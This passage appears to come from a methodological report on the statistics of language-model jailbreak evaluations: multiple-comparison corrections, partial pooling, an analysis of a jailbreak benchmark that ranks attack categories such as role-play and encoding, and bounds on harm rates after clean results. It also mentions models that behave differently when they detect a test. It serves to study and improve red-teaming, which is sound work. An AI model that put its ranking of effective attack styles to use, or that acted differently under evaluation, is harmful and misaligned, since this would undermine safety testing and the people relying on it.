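*Are You Human?* has 42 techniques, so checking which ones work better on one model than on another takes 42 tests. At the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning it shows a difference where none exists. If the two models were equally vulnerable to every technique and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%.

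The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 42 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0012. Holm's method gives the same protection but relaxes the threshold slightly after each result that passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, rather than the chance of having any false alarms. Each method has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the final report.

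Now take the most extreme result that five variants can give. All five succeed on one model and none succeeds on the other. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would divide the successes so unevenly. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs succeed, and in two of them all the successes fall on one side, so

$$p=\frac{2}{252}=0.008.$$

This is below 0.05 but well above 0.0012. A perfect split on one technique does not survive the correction.

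Fisher's test does not account for both models receiving the same five prompts. A paired sign test does, and it counts only the variants on which the models differ. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all five going the same way would be $p=2\times(1/2)^5=0.06$. This is the smallest p-value the sign test can give for five variants with one run each, so it can never reach even the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

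A perfect split would need at least seven variants to pass the corrected threshold in Fisher's test and eleven in the sign test. Real differences are rarely perfect, so they need more variants. A result of 8 out of 10 against 2 out of 10 has a $p$ of 0.02 in Fisher's test and fails, while 16 out of 20 against 4 out of 20 has a $p$ of 0.0004 and passes. Comparing all 42 techniques with each other on a single model makes 861 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.00006.

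Running each variant more times does not change this. Even if each of the five variants ran 20 times and the result was 100 successes against none, the evidence about the technique would still come from only five prompts, and the sign test would still give a p-value of 0.06.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six small models on a larger test of 1,497 exam questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed at the 0.05 level, but only three did after correction for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test of whether the models differ at all, and examining pairs only if they do. That advice also suits a benchmark with many techniques, since an overall test can use all 210 prompts at once.

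### Partial pooling

Five results give little information about one technique, but a tactic with eight such techniques has forty results. Partial pooling uses all forty to estimate each technique's rate. Each estimate falls between the technique's own score and the tactic's average, and is closer to the average when the technique has fewer results.

Suppose that the success rates of the techniques in a tactic follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=8$, which has a mean of 20%. After $s$ successes in $n$ runs of different variants, the estimate for a technique is

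$$\frac{2+s}{10+n}.$$

Using the distribution therefore has the same effect as adding ten runs, two of them successful, to each technique's results. A technique that failed in all five runs gets an estimate of 13% instead of 0%, and one that succeeded in all five gets 47% instead of 100%. If the distribution is right, pooling lowers the typical error of these estimates from 17 percentage points to 10.

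In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend models of this kind for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They also argue that these models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the rates together. This argument has some merit, since pooling moves the extreme scores most, and those cause most of the false alarms. However, how well pooling prevents false alarms depends on how good the model is.

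The main assumption is that the techniques in a group are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have said in advance which would do better. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) lists exchangeability within each group as a condition for a similar method. The assumption fails if a tactic contains one famous jailbreak that every company has trained its models to refuse and seven obscure ones. Pooling them would raise the estimate for the famous technique and lower the estimates for the others without good reason.

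Pooling can also hide an unusually strong technique, which is the result that matters most for security. A technique that succeeds every time would have an estimated success rate of only 47% after five runs, but 87% after 50 runs of different variants. A tester who finds an unusually strong technique should therefore collect more data on it rather than dismiss it.

The tester also has to estimate the distribution, and eight techniques provide little data for that. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested pooling on mathematics and science questions. They fitted a Beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to five answers per question and predicted the results of 60 attempts. On sets of 3,600 questions, pooling reduced the average error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On sets of 30 problems, it reduced the error only from 12.9 to 4.8, although the two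 collections also differed in difficulty and in the models tested. For one competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

Tironi and colleagues also applied the method to wordings instead of questions. Using 300 answers to MMLU questions, they estimated the distribution of the model's scores across prompts with an average error of 3.7 points, against 8.5 for a comparable method. A benchmark could use the same approach to estimate how much success rates vary across the variants of a technique. However, their model doesn't account for some questions being harder than others under every prompt, and an adversarial benchmark with shared base requests would have the same problem.

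### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

MLCommons published the first complete version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues used 264 base requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. To select them, they gave about 12,000 public prompts to twelve systems, kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many systems had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 from the top 75 for each hazard, preferring short, clear requests.

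The screening selected requests that most systems refuse and some do not, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests. Each request drew unsafe answers from at least 17% of the systems in the screening, but when the final eight systems received the same requests without an attack, only 11% of their answers were unsafe. The final systems may have been safer, or some of the unsafe results in the screening may have come from chance or the judge's errors.

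The eight systems all have downloadable weights, and Maple and colleagues chose them by number of downloads. Three are smaller (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Each system answered the plain requests and then the same requests in adversarial form. The team implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the analysis because the judge could not assess it reliably.

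The headline measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share with one. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Version 0.5 had reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions.

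| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe with attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
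| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The attacks brought the rates for different hazards much closer together. The rates ranged from under 2% to over 20% without an attack, but all were between 14% and 23% with one. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusals to overcome on the requests that models refuse most reliably.

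#### One run of each prompt

Maple and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each prompt, but their figures suggest they ran it once. Sending 24 requests to eight systems once gives 192 answers per hazard, and each baseline rate in the table matches a whole number of answers out of 192. The rate for violent crimes, for example, is 3 out of 192. Two runs would give 384 answers per hazard and could produce these rates only if all eleven counts were even, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The rates under attack also fit one run of each combination. Eleven attacks on 24 requests and eight systems give 2,112 answers per hazard, and every rate matches a whole number of answers out of a total between 2,109 and 2,112.

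The baseline is therefore a small sample. Sexual content is the only hazard with a negative gap, but that gap of −2.64 points could easily be due to chance, since a rate of 39 unsafe answers out of 192 has a standard error of about 3 points even if all the answers are independent. The increase for violent crimes is far too large to be due to chance.

The design also has very little variation within each attack, because the team tried several configurations of each and kept the most successful. In their paper on bijection learning, Maple and colleagues propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure to quantify how much the choice of variant matters. It is the best variant's success rate minus the average rate, divided by the best rate. The variants in the earlier example, with a best rate of 0.9 and an average of 0.4, score 0.56, and a technique whose variants all work equally well scores 0. The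 v1.0 paper acknowledges the problem but doesn't report this measure for its own attacks.

#### What the categories show

Role-play and templates had the highest success rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas (requests placed inside a rigid format such as a data structure) at 32.8%. Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, hardly above the rate for plain requests.

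These differences are large, and even the smallest category, with one attack, has 2,112 answers (264 requests to each of eight systems). But the eleven attacks cover seven categories, so at least three categories contain a single attack. In those categories, the answers measure how well the one attack works, but not how much other attacks of the same kind would differ.

If the success rates of attacks within a category typically differ from the category's average by 10 percentage points, the difference between two categories with one attack each would have a standard error of at least 14 points, however many requests the tester used. A gap of 22 points, roughly that between role-play and encoding, would be only about one and a half standard errors. The benchmark gives good evidence that its role-play attacks beat its encoding attacks on these systems, but much weaker evidence that role-play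 beats encoding in general, though the finding agrees with earlier research on narrative and template attacks.

#### Negative gaps

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. The gap averaged about 21 points across the three smaller systems, so it must have averaged close to zero across the five larger ones.

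Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. Each system's baseline rests on 264 answers, and at an unsafe rate of 11% the standard error is about 2 points. The explanations described earlier also remain possible: a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak or fail to understand the request, and the judge may err. Maple and colleagues say that their results cannot separate these explanations. They may later test whether models refuse because of the jailbreak's form or because of the request inside it.

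Differences in ability also complicate comparisons between smaller and larger models. A model just good enough to read an encoded request may comply with it, unless its safety training covered that encoding, while a weaker model fails to understand the request.

#### How much could the judge explain?

The judge was a group of language models that scored each answer on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it provides useful help. For most hazards, the top score on either scale makes an answer unsafe. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

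The 37.9% false-positive rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge wrongly flagged that share of safe answers everywhere, at least 37.9% of all answers would count as unsafe, even if every model refused every request. The reported share was only 18.65%. For plain requests about violent crime, the judge cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 2% of safe answers.

The judge's error rate must therefore vary widely between kinds of answer, which makes the Resilience Gap hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers to plain requests and 10% of safe answers to attacks, the unsafe rate would be about 7 points higher for attacks even if the models behaved the same. That would account for nearly the whole gap, though nobody has shown that it happened. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference system, which cancels only errors that affect all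 systems equally.

The human labels are also limited. They cover 859 answers to 15 requests, and none of those answers came from two of the attacks that the team added later. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but only one person labelled each of the rest. MLCommons withheld each system's results by hazard and by category because it could not yet give margins of error that included the judge's mistakes. Scoring more answers with the present judge would only measure its verdicts more precisely. MLCommons plans a larger set of labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

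### When nothing succeeds

A score of zero is easy to mistake for proof of safety. If a technique succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the one-sided 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a technique fails in all five runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 45%, because a technique that works 45% of the time fails five times in a row in about one test out of twenty. The bound falls to 14% after 20 runs without a success, 3% after 100 and 1% after 299. For larger samples, the rule of three approximates it as $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs.

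Zeros are also common when there are many techniques. If all 42 techniques in a benchmark worked 20% of the time, about 14 of them would show no success in five runs, and only chance would separate them from the rest. If a technique has no successes in 299 runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, but each such bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 42 rates are below 1%, the tester would need 670 runs without a success for each technique.

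The bound applies to the technique only if these runs use different variants. Suppose that 30% of the possible variants always work and the rest never do. A tester who draws five variants has a $0.7^5$, or 17%, chance of getting only failures. Running each of the five 60 times doesn't change that chance, because the repeats add no new variants. If all 300 runs fail, they show that the average success rate of those five prompts is below 1%, but the share of untried variants that work could still be as high as 45%.

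Stopping a test early to save money is especially risky when the success rate is near zero. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, developed a program that stops testing an item or a group of items once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. However, a series of early failures can make an estimate look more precise than it is, so the program multiplies the estimate's uncertainty by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

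### How much evidence is a zero?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that a model produces harmful answers at a rate $p$, and that it does so at a lower rate $rp$. In most of the examples $r$ is 0.5, so the question is whether the rate is really half as high. A result with no harmful answers in $n$ independent trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

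$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds by 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the result should hardly change anyone's mind, because both hypotheses predict that nothing will probably happen. To multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, a tester needs about

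$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

trials. The requirement grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| What a clean result should achieve | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of missing a rate of $p$ | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

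At some point, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that testers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

Kaur applied these formulas to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to set a limit of 1% on the harm rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model halves a 1% harm rate, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the eight suites, that chance is between 15% and 59%.

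The audit is mostly about the size of the suites. Kaur took the number of prompts from each suite but assumed the harm rates, and one of the suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests. The power figures treat the two models' results as separate samples, so pairing the results by prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed. Grouping prompts by template would increase it. If a suite has 25 prompts from each template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

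Kaur correctly concludes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Both results, however, favour the safer hypothesis of a 0.5% harm rate over the 1% hypothesis, and the clean one favours it more. One harmful answer in 520 is a rate of about 0.2%, which fits 0.5% better than 1%. A single harmful answer still proves that the model can produce such an answer, a possibility that no number of failed attempts can rule out.

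#### What counts as one trial?

Kaur also gives an example of unclear reporting. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a refusal in four of 328 cases. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, so there were 1,640 answers. The four cases give a rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual answers, but readers cannot calculate the rate per answer because the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

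When an expert adapts each attempt to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial, because a hundred failed attempts that start from one person's mistaken idea are not independent. Kaur extends the formula to such campaigns by replacing the two harm rates with the chance that the campaign finds a harmful answer in an unsafe model ($q_1$) and in an acceptable one ($q_0$). If a campaign finds a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%.

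If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models gives only $q_1$, so it cannot distinguish these two campaigns. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness. The estimate would be too optimistic if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

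#### Which gaps does more data close?

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test prompts must represent the prompts the model will receive, and good results must carry over to prompts unlike those in the test. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps only with the first condition, and only if the prompts are close to independent and the harm is not too rare.

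To check whether test prompts are representative, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages. Prompts within the benchmarks had a text similarity of about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real messages. The benchmarks therefore do not resemble ordinary conversation, but their designers never intended them to. The comparison does not show whether they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Without some link between the benchmarks and real attacks, finding no harmful responses to the test prompts does not limit how high the harm rate in use could be, because a harmful behaviour could appear only with prompts that the benchmark does not include.

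Results from a larger benchmark may not carry over either, because a model that has learned to refuse particular wordings might still answer the same request in the past tense, in another language or in code. Kaur recommends reporting how consistent the results are across rewordings of the same request, and how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families left out of the test.
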